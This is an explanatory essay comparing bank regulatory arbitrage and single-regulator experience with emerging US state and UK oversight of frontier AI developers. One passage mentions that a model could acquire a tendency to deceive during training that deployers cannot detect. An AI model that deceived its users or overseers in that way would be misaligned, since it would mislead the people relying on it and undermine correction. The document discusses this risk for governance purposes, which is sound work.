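The best-known firm to switch regulators was Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender. In November 2006 it announced that it would give up its national bank charter and become a thrift, moving $88.9 billion of assets to the OTS, the thrift supervisor that also oversaw AIG, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). Until then, the OCC had supervised its bank and the Federal Reserve had supervised the parent company. Countrywide said publicly that it wanted one regulator that understood housing.

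Countrywide's internal papers gave other reasons. *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, quotes a briefing paper that described the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve and said it "generally is considered a less sophisticated regulator". Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, wrote that the Fed seemed "troubled by pay options while the OTS is not". Pay-option mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew, brought in much of Countrywide's profit.

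The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) also sought more institutions to supervise. In the agency's *Annual Report 2007* (2007), its director described promoting the thrift charter to executives at banking conferences, where the OTS had a new information booth.

This is unusually direct evidence of motive, but the effect of the switch is harder to show. The OTS approved it in March 2007, when Countrywide had already made most of the loans that would ruin it, so lax supervision by the OTS can't have been the main cause. HousingWire reported that the switch let Countrywide avoid recording an immediate charge when it eased the terms of a loan, if it could persuade the OTS that the collateral was still good. Countrywide eased the terms of about 2,000 loans in a single month.

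Large firms were also leaving the OTS. American Banker reported that Citigroup had decided to move $174 billion of assets from thrift charters into its national bank, about twice what Countrywide was bringing to the OTS. Citigroup's move suggests that banks consider more than lenience when choosing a regulator.

### Changing the legal form and keeping the risk

Conduits are the clearest case of arbitrage among the off-balance-sheet entities that banks used before the crisis, because the banks' risk barely changed. Conduits borrowed by issuing commercial paper, short-term debt that has to be renewed every few weeks or months, and the bank behind each one guaranteed that investors would be repaid.

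*Securitization without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains why banks put loans in conduits. A bank that kept $100 of ordinary loans on its own books needed about $8 of capital. From 2004, American rules required only a tenth of that, 80 cents, if a conduit held the loans and the bank promised liquidity support. In theory, this support covered temporary cash shortages, not bad loans. But banks drafted the guarantees to pay out nearly always before an asset formally defaulted, which protected investors against bad loans as well.

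By the summer of 2007, conduits had $1.3 trillion of this paper outstanding. Banks with less capital used the guarantees more, as one would expect if the purpose was to save capital. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for a conduit's assets as for a bank's own, and their banks didn't set up such conduits. When investors stopped renewing the paper in August 2007, nearly all of them got their money back, and the banks took the losses.

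Divided oversight had little to do with this. One supervisor often oversaw both the bank and its guarantees, and a single regulator with the same capital rule would have created the same incentive. Spain and Portugal prevented the problem with a better capital rule.

### Lending where the rules are looser

In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) tracked bank money from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. Banks sent more to countries with fewer regulations than they faced at home. This pattern was much stronger where the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well, because banks still wanted courts that would enforce their loans.

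*When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) examines how banks lend, which capital flows do not show, using data on 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks that faced higher capital requirements or tighter limits on their activities at home had lower lending standards abroad, and the effect was stronger where home supervision was weak. Strict rules at home may therefore move some risk abroad instead of removing it.

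Neither study had anything like the rotation to rule out other explanations. Countries that regulate banks differently also differ in growth, taxes and much else, and statistical controls can account for only some of these differences.

### Three state laws for AI developers

A bank can choose its regulator by choosing its charter, and that choice can lower standards. No American AI law gives developers a similar choice. A developer that serves customers across the country has to obey both California's and New York's laws, so in practice the shorter deadline or the stricter duty tends to govern. Overlapping state laws are therefore more likely to raise standards.

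California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not require outside audits.

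New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

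Suppose two developers have each trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In 2026 one earns $490 million and the other $510 million. In 2027 their duties in California and New York differ like this:

| Duty | $490 million | $510 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model (California) | Yes | Yes, with more on its risk assessments |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days (California) | Yes, but with no civil penalty for failing to | Yes, with a penalty of up to $1 million |
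| Report one within 72 hours (New York) | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework (both) | No | Yes |
| Tell the state about risks from models in internal use (California) | No | Yes |

The models could be equally dangerous. Still, few companies would turn away $20 million of sales to avoid this paperwork, and a developer growing at the industry's usual pace would cross the revenue threshold within months anyway. Annual audits in Illinois will add to the cost of being "large", but probably not by enough to make staying below the threshold worthwhile.

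### What a developer could exploit

A company can't get under California's revenue threshold by splitting itself into subsidiaries, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliates. The bigger gap is for laboratories that have raised billions from investors but sell nothing. They have almost no revenue, so they stay out of the "large" class without restructuring, however capable their models are.

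A developer whose largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train isn't a frontier developer under California's law, whatever it earns. The law counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a company can't stay below the threshold by stopping the original training early and fine-tuning the model afterwards. It does not expressly count the computing used to train a larger model whose answers the developer then used to train a smaller one (distillation). It also doesn't count the computing a model uses to work through a problem after release. Both distillation and this later computing can make a model more capable while it stays below the threshold.

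A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, lets anyone download, run and alter the model. SB 53 counts this as deployment, so the developer has to publish its report. A company that later removes the model's safeguards may be too small for any of the three laws to cover, and it may be abroad.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a model, so a developer can delay the report by using the model only inside the company. Large developers must still send California summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use, but smaller developers do not have to.

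A developer would probably have to give up its Californian customers to escape the law. Moving its office out of San Francisco while keeping those customers would achieve little.

Almost all of this is hypothetical. No developer is known to have shrunk a training run or held down its revenue to avoid one of these laws, although this would be hard for outsiders to detect because leading developers rarely publish how much computing they use. The laws are also very new. In the best-documented response to regulation, Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold its next models that handle images as well as text from the European Union, because it found the regulatory environment there unpredictable. Its complaint was mainly about data protection. Withholding a product isn't arbitrage in the sense used for banks, since Europeans faced less risk from models they couldn't use.

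SB 53 does give developers one real choice of regulator. California may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as its own, and developers may then follow that standard instead. Thrift charters came with no such condition, and Countrywide might have gained much less from its move if they had.

### The case for keeping regulators different

Some economists think that letting firms choose among competing regulators has benefits. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, examined banks that switched among the three US federal bank regulators and found support for this view. Regulators seemed to specialise, and banks that were changing strategy could improve their performance by switching. Some may have switched to escape examiners who, to avoid trouble for themselves, discouraged anything new.

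*Banks can choose their own regulators* (University of Missouri, 2019) reports that many new banks choose the most stringent regulator, whatever the quality of their own risk management, because it makes them look safe. That appearance may be misleading, but the preference for strict regulators works against a race to the bottom. Interest in switching regulators has risen again. *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?* (Alix, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says more banks are considering it, often because they plan to grow or enter new markets.

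In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), the Yale law professor Roberta Romano criticises the Basel accords, the international agreements on bank capital, and makes the case for more diverse rules. She argues that regulators can't know the right rule in advance because markets change too fast. If every country adopts the same rule and it is wrong, banks everywhere make the same mistake, so harmonised rules can increase the systemic risk they are meant to reduce. The early Basel rules, for example, required half as much capital against a home mortgage as against an ordinary business loan, which encouraged banks in many countries to invest heavily in mortgages.

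A shared rule creates the same problem of common exposure as a shared model. Romano would let a country depart from Basel only after other countries had reviewed its plan. Those countries would monitor the results and could withdraw permission if the departure made the wider system riskier.

Her argument is strongest when regulators try different methods. It is much weaker when they apply the same method with different degrees of effort, as the state and federal bank supervisors did. It also depends on firms staying with their current regulators. If they can all move to the most lenient one, they end up under a single set of rules that is probably bad.

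The state AI laws are less diverse than one might expect from their number. New York copied California's $500 million revenue threshold, so if revenue is a poor guide to danger, both states will overlook the same developers. Illinois's audits are more useful as an experiment, because California and New York will be able to see whether outside auditors find problems that developers leave out of their own reports.

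## Functional regulation: supervising the activity, the firm or the supplier

Banks that switched charters or moved loans into conduits were exploiting rules that depended on legal form. Under the functional model, a regulator's authority depends on the activity, so a firm gains nothing by changing its legal form. Supporters sum up the principle as "same activity, same risk, same regulation".

Governments face a similar choice over AI. They can regulate its uses, the models or the companies that develop them. The record in finance suggests that activity rules can protect customers well but can't keep a large, complicated firm safe. Britain and the European Union have also begun to supervise some of the suppliers that banks depend on. None of Britain's nine designated suppliers, or of the 19 on the EU's first list, mainly develops AI models.

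### How activity rules close some gaps and open others

*FSOC and Systemic Risk* (Money and Banking, 2017) argues that what a financial firm does matters more to the system than its size. If regulators raise capital requirements only for banks, risky lending may move to firms with a different licence. Subprime lenders that were not banks are an example. A rule for all mortgages, whoever made them, would have covered those lenders too.

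A bank and an investment fund could make identical loans and still need different rules, because they do not carry the "same risk". A bank that lends out its customers' deposits can suffer a run, while a fund whose investors have agreed to wait ten years for their money cannot.

The IMF (2014) illustrates how each approach can fail. A risky activity can move to another type of firm if the rules cover only one type, and firms can take up a different risky activity if the rules cover only one activity.

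Someone also has to define the activity, as the long disputes between America's securities and futures regulators show. The SEC had let stock exchanges trade "index participations", contracts that tracked a basket of shares. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that the contracts were both securities and futures. That put them under the exclusive authority of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), so the stock exchanges had to stop trading them.

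After the 2008 crisis, Congress divided oversight of credit default swaps between the SEC and the CFTC. The SEC oversees swaps that protect against a single company's default, and the CFTC oversees those that cover a broad index of companies. A dealer that sells both must follow two sets of rules for one business. The split also allows a new kind of regulatory arbitrage, in which firms change which rules apply by redesigning the product instead of the company.

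### Risks that come from a combination of activities

*Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, by Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) of the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes rules that constrain one activity on its own from rules that constrain a firm as a whole. It identifies a problem that better definitions would not solve, which is that some risks arise only when a firm combines activities. Taking deposits is fairly safe if the money stays in cash, and long-term lending is fairly safe if the lender has borrowed for just as long. A bank does both with the same money, which exposes it to runs.

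Suppose a company has two businesses, each of which could need $8 billion in cash in a bad week. Each business has its own activity rule, which requires the company to be able to find $8 billion. A company with $10 billion in the bank satisfies both rules, but it can't cover the $16 billion it could need if the two bad weeks coincide. Something similar happened to AIG in September 2008, when its swaps and its securities lending both needed cash at the same time.

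If regulators made the company set aside separate cash for each business, each regulator would have to check that the other had not counted the same money, and they would then be supervising the whole firm.

Borio and colleagues also reject the common view that rules against systemic risk should give competitors a level playing field. A bank whose failure would hurt the whole economy may need stricter rules than a small rival that makes the same loans.

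In *Fintech regulation* (2021), Restoy similarly sees a strong case for relying more on entity-based rules for technology companies that move into finance. In a passage that Skinner (2021) quotes, Restoy accepts that activity-based rules may be adequate for protecting consumers and stopping money laundering, but calls entity-based rules indispensable for financial stability.

This question is still politically contested in the United States, where a 2017 Treasury report recommended concentrating on risky activities instead of individual firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Case Against Activity-Based Financial Regulation* (2017) notes that insurers had long favoured that approach. They clearly stood to benefit from it, since AIG was the best-known example of a dangerous firm outside banking. *Complementary Macroprudential Regulation of Nonbank Entities and Activities*, by Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz,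 treats the two approaches as complements, which fits the evidence better than choosing one.

### Regulating uses, models or developers

A rule about how lenders may use AI to judge loan applications regulates an activity, so it applies to any model from any developer. A rule for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing regulates a product, and a rule for large AI companies regulates an entity.

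The case for regulating uses is that harm depends heavily on context. A made-up fact matters far more in a prescription than in a short story, and a medical regulator knows more about prescriptions than an AI regulator would. Rules on uses also leave developers free to experiment. They work for models that anyone can download and alter, and a developer can't escape them by staying under a size threshold.

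The best objection is that the people who use a model often can't detect or fix its flaws. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that a tendency to deceive could enter a model during training, before it has any users. A hospital could follow every rule about medical AI and still not detect that tendency.

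They also argue that use rules can be very burdensome. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Because the bill also covered the small choices that lead up to a decision, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment for the platform's algorithm. This objection is weaker, because a legislature could write a narrower bill.

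Ball and Ramakrishnan want to regulate large developers instead. They compare developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. A widely used AI system needs continuous attention from its developer, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

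Some risks don't belong to any single model. A spy could steal a developer's research secrets, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems. A developer might also have one model that is very capable of acting on its own but lacks knowledge about making biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if each passed its own test. Borio and colleagues make the same kind of argument about combined activities in finance.

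Rules that cover only models above a computing threshold can also miss capable ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold that California legislators had proposed that year. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law covering only models with proven dangerous abilities would be worse, because developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

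Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. A spending test would cover a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing, whereas California's revenue test does not class such a laboratory as "large".

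But spending is only a rough guide to danger. The FSB noted in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a high-performing model, R1, at lower cost. A developer that catches up cheaply could be as dangerous as a company that spends $1 billion. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, supervising the developer does little to control what others do with them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that legislators can adjust a spending threshold less often, because companies' spending changes more slowly than their models do. But the threshold would still miss a dangerous model from a developer whose spending falls below it.

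They don't propose abolishing the other kinds of rule, and the strengths of each kind suggest a division much like Restoy's. Rules on use suit harm to a particular customer or patient, while rules on developers suit security failures and flaws that arise in training, which no deployer can fix.

### The supplier outside the perimeter

A bank regulator can order a bank to manage its suppliers carefully, but until recently regulators in most countries had no direct power over the suppliers. The United States was a partial exception because the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets banking regulators examine companies that do work such as bookkeeping or data processing for banks.

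A bank may know little about the AI it buys. In a 2026 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, against 77% for systems they had built themselves (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For the outside systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

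Outside suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms considered highly important, up from 35%. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the regulators warned against direct comparisons between years because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. Of the 196 respondents, 105 completed the full survey.

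### Critical suppliers in Britain and the EU

Britain and the EU now let financial authorities oversee certain suppliers directly. Britain calls these suppliers critical third parties, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has a similar category for technology suppliers.

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury, generally on the financial regulators' recommendation | The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities, jointly |
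| Main criteria | Whether a disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system | The effect of a large failure, the importance of the firms that rely on the supplier, their reliance on it for critical work, and how hard it is to replace |
| Powers over the supplier | Demand information, make and enforce rules, and as a last resort restrict its services to financial firms | Demand information, inspect, make recommendations, and impose daily penalties for refusing to cooperate |
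| Designated | Nine by 17 November 2026 | 19 on the first list, of November 2025 |

British regulators can write rules that bind the supplier. The European authorities can only recommend changes, but if the supplier ignores them, national supervisors can ultimately make financial firms stop using it. This threat is strong against a small supplier but much less believable against a cloud company that half the banks in a country use.

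The first four British designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). Designated suppliers must comply with resilience rules that the financial regulators set and enforce (the law firm Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, 2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply financial software, data and payment services (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The government expects the number of designated suppliers to stay small.

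Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop general-purpose models, but they are on the list because of their cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the British list or the EU's first one. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Of the two groups, the Treasury had designated only cloud providers by early December.

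Designating a developer would also have limited effect, because British oversight covers only the resilience of the services that a supplier provides to financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Resilience mostly means staying online and recovering quickly. A model that was always available but gave every bank the same wrong answer might well meet the standard. These regimes are therefore much better suited to dealing with outages than with hidden flaws. Designation would not have given British banks earlier access to Mythos either, since it covers services that a company already sells.

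The regulators may still reach developers indirectly. British rules make a designated supplier manage the risks in its supply chain, so a cloud company that offers another company's model to banks may have to question the developer closely about those risks. The regulators would again learn about the developer from its customer, although a large cloud company has far more bargaining power than most banks.

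The regulators are also seeking views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### Measuring dependence on a few companies

An authority needs to know which suppliers matter before it can designate them. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It found that specialised chips were the most concentrated layer. The largest technology companies are active in several layers at once, so a bank that thinks it has three suppliers may depend on one company for all three.

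The FSB suggests indicators for several separate questions:

- *Criticality.* How many critical services rely on outside AI, and which suppliers do firms name in their plans for surviving a crisis?
- *Concentration.* How many services, and how many critical ones, depend on a single supplier or on closely connected ones? What is each supplier's market share?
- *Substitutability.* How many competitors are there, and how much money and time would it take to switch?
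- *Systemic importance.* How many of the most important banks use outside AI for critical operations, and what share of the sector's assets do such firms hold?

No single indicator is enough to judge the risk a supplier poses. A model that only three banks use could be a serious danger if those banks clear most of the country's payments and would need a year to switch, while a translation tool that every bank uses may be easy to replace in an afternoon.

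The available figures mostly cover concentration. In the British surveys, the three most popular suppliers of AI models accounted for 18% of the suppliers that firms named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. For cloud and computing services, the top three had 79% in 2026, according to DIGIT. These percentages reflect how often firms use a supplier but don't show what would stop working without it.

Authorities know much less about substitutability, or how easily firms could replace their AI services. The FSB surveyed its members early in 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions, plus one international organisation. It found little evidence that they were examining substitutability in depth. Most relied on surveys of financial firms, which generally left out the AI suppliers. Counting competitors can also mislead, since rival models sometimes share the same flaws.

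### The Mills Review

In July 2026 the FCA published *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), in which one of its executive directors examined AI in retail finance. According to a summary by the law firm Skadden (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026, *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*), the review concluded that supervision could not remain firm-by-firm when so many firms depended on the same AI, which is the argument about common exposure.

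The review's first recommendation also concerns a clear case of "same activity, same regulation". People now ask general-purpose chatbots about pensions, mortgages and debt. A company that gives personal investment advice as a business normally needs the FCA's permission, but a chatbot may provide something very similar from outside the regulatory perimeter. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* says the review gave the FCA three to six months to study the scale and effects of this. The FCA should then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter or leave things as they are.

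Holding chatbots to the full rules for financial advisers could backfire. A chatbot may get one question about pensions among a thousand about other things, so its developer might block such questions rather than comply. People who can't afford an adviser would then lose some useful help along with some bad advice.

For the longer term, Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers over critical third parties. It could also seek more powers under the "designated activities" regime, which lets the FCA make rules for an activity even when the company doing it is not an authorised financial firm. The third-party powers would help with failures at a shared supplier, and the designated-activity powers with bad advice to consumers. Neither would give the FCA general authority over how developers train their models.

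### If every sector supervises the same developers

Health, energy and telecoms regulators could all copy the financial regimes. If regulators in ten sectors each supervised the same five important developers, a country would have 50 supervisory relationships, each with its own questionnaires, tests and incident reports. Some supervision is already duplicated across borders, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg are on both the British and EU lists. British and European authorities have signed an agreement to share information about such suppliers.

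Regulators' demands could also conflict. A health regulator might want a model to stay exactly as it was when doctors tested it, while a bank regulator might want a security fix installed immediately. The developer could run separate versions for hospitals and banks, but it would then have to find and repair some flaws twice.

Worse, ten regimes could leave the information as divided as before, with each regulator counting a model's users only in its own sector. Less well-funded regulators, such as those in education, might never build a regime.

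Insurers may come across the problem first, because they sell cover to all these sectors and one flaw in a widely used model could bring claims from hospitals and banks at the same time. Many existing policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, and Regulation Tomorrow warns that this creates uncalculated concentrations of risk around the developers of such models.

A cheaper arrangement would have one central body deal with each developer while the sector regulators told it what depended on that developer's models. Britain's financial regulators already do something like this on a small scale by overseeing critical suppliers jointly. DORA makes financial firms keep a register of their technology contracts, and the European authorities used those registers to choose the first 19 suppliers to oversee. If hospitals, power companies and schools kept similar registers, the central body could count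 how many of them relied on each model. It would still need legal authority over developers to make them fix anything.

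## The single regulator: Britain's Financial Services Authority and the cross-country evidence

If the United States had had a single financial regulator, Countrywide would have had no rival agency to join, and one supervisor would have seen both of the businesses that drained AIG's cash. Britain was the first large industrial country to try a single regulator. Its Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over bank supervision from the Bank of England in 1998. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) explains that an Act of Parliament made the FSA the single regulator for financial services in 2000. In September 2007 Northern Rock, a bank the FSA supervised, suffered the first run on a British retail bank since Victorian times. Britain replaced the FSA with two bodies in 2013.

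### The case for one regulator

A company that combines banking, insurance and securities can move a risk from one business to another. A single supervisor with access to all the accounts can follow that risk. New products are less likely to go unsupervised because no agency is responsible for them, and politicians know whom to blame when something goes wrong. A merger should also save money, since one agency needs only one computer system and one legal department.

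Čihák and Podpiera (2006), in the IMF working paper *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?*, found that countries with a fully integrated supervisor did not employ significantly fewer supervisory staff. They did find better supervision. Integrated supervisors came closer to international standards in insurance and securities, and their work was more consistent across sectors, even after allowing for how rich each country was. But the scores for meeting these standards date from before the financial crisis, when the standards paid little attention to risks to the whole system.

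*The Turner Review* (2009), an analysis of the crisis by Adair Turner, FSA chairman from 2008, found no apparent arguments against combining the prudential supervision of banks, insurers and other firms. Turner cited AIG as an example of the risks of supervising them separately. He was much less sure about putting prudential and conduct supervision in the same agency.

### Three authorities and a memorandum

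The FSA was the only regulator, but it shared responsibility for financial stability with the Bank of England and the Treasury. The three set out their duties in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006), which updated one from 1997:

| | Main duties | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| FSA | Authorise and supervise firms and markets | Lend to a bank in trouble |
| Bank of England | Oversee payment systems, keep "a broad overview of the system as a whole", carry out emergency lending | Set an individual bank's capital or liquidity requirements |
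| Treasury | Propose the laws, authorise emergency support, answer to Parliament | Take part in day-to-day supervision |

The memorandum provided for extensive information sharing. A deputy governor of the Bank sat on the FSA's board, and the FSA's chairman sat on the Bank's. The Bank had free access to the FSA's supervisory records, and officials from all three authorities met every month. Another of the memorandum's principles was to avoid duplication, so that no authority would second-guess another.

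In 2004 the three authorities identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing financial firm. Some work followed, but according to the NAO they did not consider it a priority. Yet when they published the updated framework in March 2006, the Bank of England's notice, *Memorandum of Understanding for Financial Stability* (2006), called the original "robust and effective".

### How the FSA supervised Northern Rock

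Northern Rock was a former building society that grew quickly by making mortgages. It raised most of its money in financial markets, through short-term borrowing and the sale of securities backed by its loans, and much less from savers. This worked only while investors kept lending. The FSA classed Northern Rock as a "high impact" firm, meaning its failure could do a lot of damage.

After the run, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, asked the agency's internal auditors to review its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007. Besides the turnover of department heads and the heavy workloads, they found problems with almost every part of the process:

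- *The wrong specialists.* Until June 2006 the department in charge of the bank dealt mainly with insurance groups. The bank then moved to a team whose only other firm was an insurance group, and joined other banks only in February 2007, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008).
- *Little contact.* Supervisors held eight meetings with the bank in over two and a half years, five of them on one day and two by telephone. The average for the five largest retail banks was 43, Moore (2008) reported in *The blame game*. None of the three department heads met the bank's senior managers.
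- *No financial analysis.* In February 2006 an internal panel reviewed the bank's risks. FSA procedures did not require supervisors to give the panel any developed financial analysis, so they gave it none. Such an analysis might have shown how unusual the bank's funding was.
- *A longer gap between reviews.* The supervisory team proposed another full review in two years, but managers chose three, according to Pollock (2008), in *FSA's many failings*.
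- *No list of problems to fix.* Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm without a "risk mitigation programme", the FSA's usual way of making a firm correct its weaknesses.

The FSA had the authority to intervene and at least some of the relevant information. Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* describes a parliamentary hearing at which the MP Michael Fallon asked why the FSA had done nothing if it had known for two years that the bank's reliance on borrowing from other banks was "extreme". Sants replied that nobody could have foreseen the combination of events that brought the bank down. He also said that three of the FSA's more than 2,000 staff worked on Northern Rock permanently, although other teams visited regularly.

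The main problem was that the FSA did not use the authority it had, and merging the agencies had not prevented this. The merger may even have made one mistake easier to make, since a separate insurance regulator would never have been in charge of a mortgage bank.

The FSA's board maintained that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome (statement reprinted in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*). The board had an obvious interest in saying so but may have been right. Requiring the bank to hold more cash in 2006 would have given it more time, though perhaps not enough to survive a market that stayed shut for months.

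The auditors also found that Northern Rock was an extreme case and did not reflect how the FSA usually supervised important firms. But one neglected team in the FSA can't also explain the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland, a far larger bank that needed a government rescue in 2008. In its later report on that case, summarised in MPA's *Treasury Committee forces FSA report into RBS failure*, the FSA blamed the bank's managers and board first, but accepted that flaws in its own approach meant it had not challenged the bank enough.

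### The run in September 2007

Markets stopped lending to banks like Northern Rock in August 2007. According to Pollock, the FSA had assumed that the Bank of England would always keep a bank from running out of cash. In its report, the FSA complained that the Bank had not put money into the markets when the trouble began. A spokesman for the Bank pointed out that day-to-day supervision of Northern Rock was the FSA's job.

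Northern Rock applied to the Bank for an emergency loan, and the news leaked before the authorities were ready to announce it. Savers queued to withdraw their money from Friday 14 September until the government guaranteed their deposits on Monday 17 September.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, held the bank's directors chiefly responsible, but found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty". The MPs thought the three authorities should have completed and announced the emergency loan within hours, but it took days. Officials had also made no plans for announcing a guarantee. The committee blamed this partly on the lack of a clear leader.

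The MPs wanted to keep the three-way arrangement rather than move to a more unified system, and to put a single authority other than the FSA in charge of failing banks. They argued that regulation needed some "creative tension" between bodies. When the government later proposed its own changes, the committee called them largely cosmetic. MPA's *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities* reports that the committee complained that many bodies now had formal responsibility for financial stability, where previously none had.

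### Underlap between the FSA and the Bank

Turner thought the failure to look at the whole system mattered far more to the crisis than any mistake in supervising a particular firm. The Bank of England concentrated on its inflation target and the FSA on individual firms. Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank, described the problem as "underlap", a gap between the two institutions' responsibilities, rather than overlap. The Bank's staff did some excellent work on financial stability, but neither institution changed policy in response.

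Britain removed the boundaries between its banking, insurance and securities regulators but created a new one when it took bank supervision away from the central bank. A single regulator will always have a boundary with some other public body, and in Britain that boundary separated the people who studied the financial system from the people who could tell banks to hold more capital.

Britain's problem was closer to missing authority than to divided information, because no body had both the duty to act on system-wide risks and the tools to do so, such as higher capital requirements during a lending boom. The memorandum already required information-sharing, and the Bank published its analysis, so better sharing would not have been enough. Parliament eventually gave the duty and the tools to a committee at the Bank.

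### Did conduct work crowd out prudential work?

Turner's other explanation was that the FSA's supervision of banks, in hindsight, seemed biased towards conduct. In good economic times a bank failure looks remote, while customers complain about bad sales practices every day. The law may have encouraged this bias, because none of the FSA's four statutory objectives expressly mentioned the soundness of banks. The objectives were to maintain market confidence, promote public understanding of finance, protect consumers and fight financial crime.

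The auditors' findings fit this explanation but don't prove it. They worried that basic prudential work, including checks on liquidity, had been "squeezed out", but they attributed this to priorities and a shortage of staff, not specifically to conduct work. The department that oversaw big banks had lost 20 staff in four years while its workload grew. Turner blamed the introduction of the Basel II capital rules, which was also prudential work, for absorbing many of the FSA's most skilled people.

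As a counterexample, the FSA greatly strengthened its prudential supervision of insurers between 2002 and 2004, while also doing conduct work in that sector. The reform followed the troubles of Equitable Life, an insurer that closed to new customers in 2000 because it couldn't meet its pension guarantees. A combined agency can evidently give prudential work enough attention, although the FSA may have done so only because of the scandal.

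Turner's comparisons with other countries suggest that neither the number of agencies nor the number of supervisors explains much about how well a country prevented bank failures. One American agency alone had more than 30 staff on site at a bank the size of Citibank, while a major British bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors even after the FSA's reforms, none permanently on site. Yet the American system had been no better at preventing failures. Canada and Spain had both come through the crisis relatively well, although Canada's prudential regulator was separate from its central bank and Spain's central bank supervised banks itself. Turner was writing in early 2009, however, and in 2012 Spain needed European loans to rescue its banks.

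### Measuring how concentrated supervision is

Statistical studies try to get beyond such examples by comparing many countries. The one that bears most directly on single regulators is *The economic crisis* (Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn, 2013), which compared 102 countries to see which features of supervision went with greater economic resilience in 2008 and 2009.

To measure consolidation they adapted the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. Each agency has a share of the country's supervisory powers, and the index is the sum of the squared shares:

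H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A simple version treats banking, insurance and securities as equal thirds:

| Arrangement | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| A separate agency for each sector | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Two agencies that each have half the powers in every sector | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.50 |
| One agency for two sectors, another for the third | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.56 |
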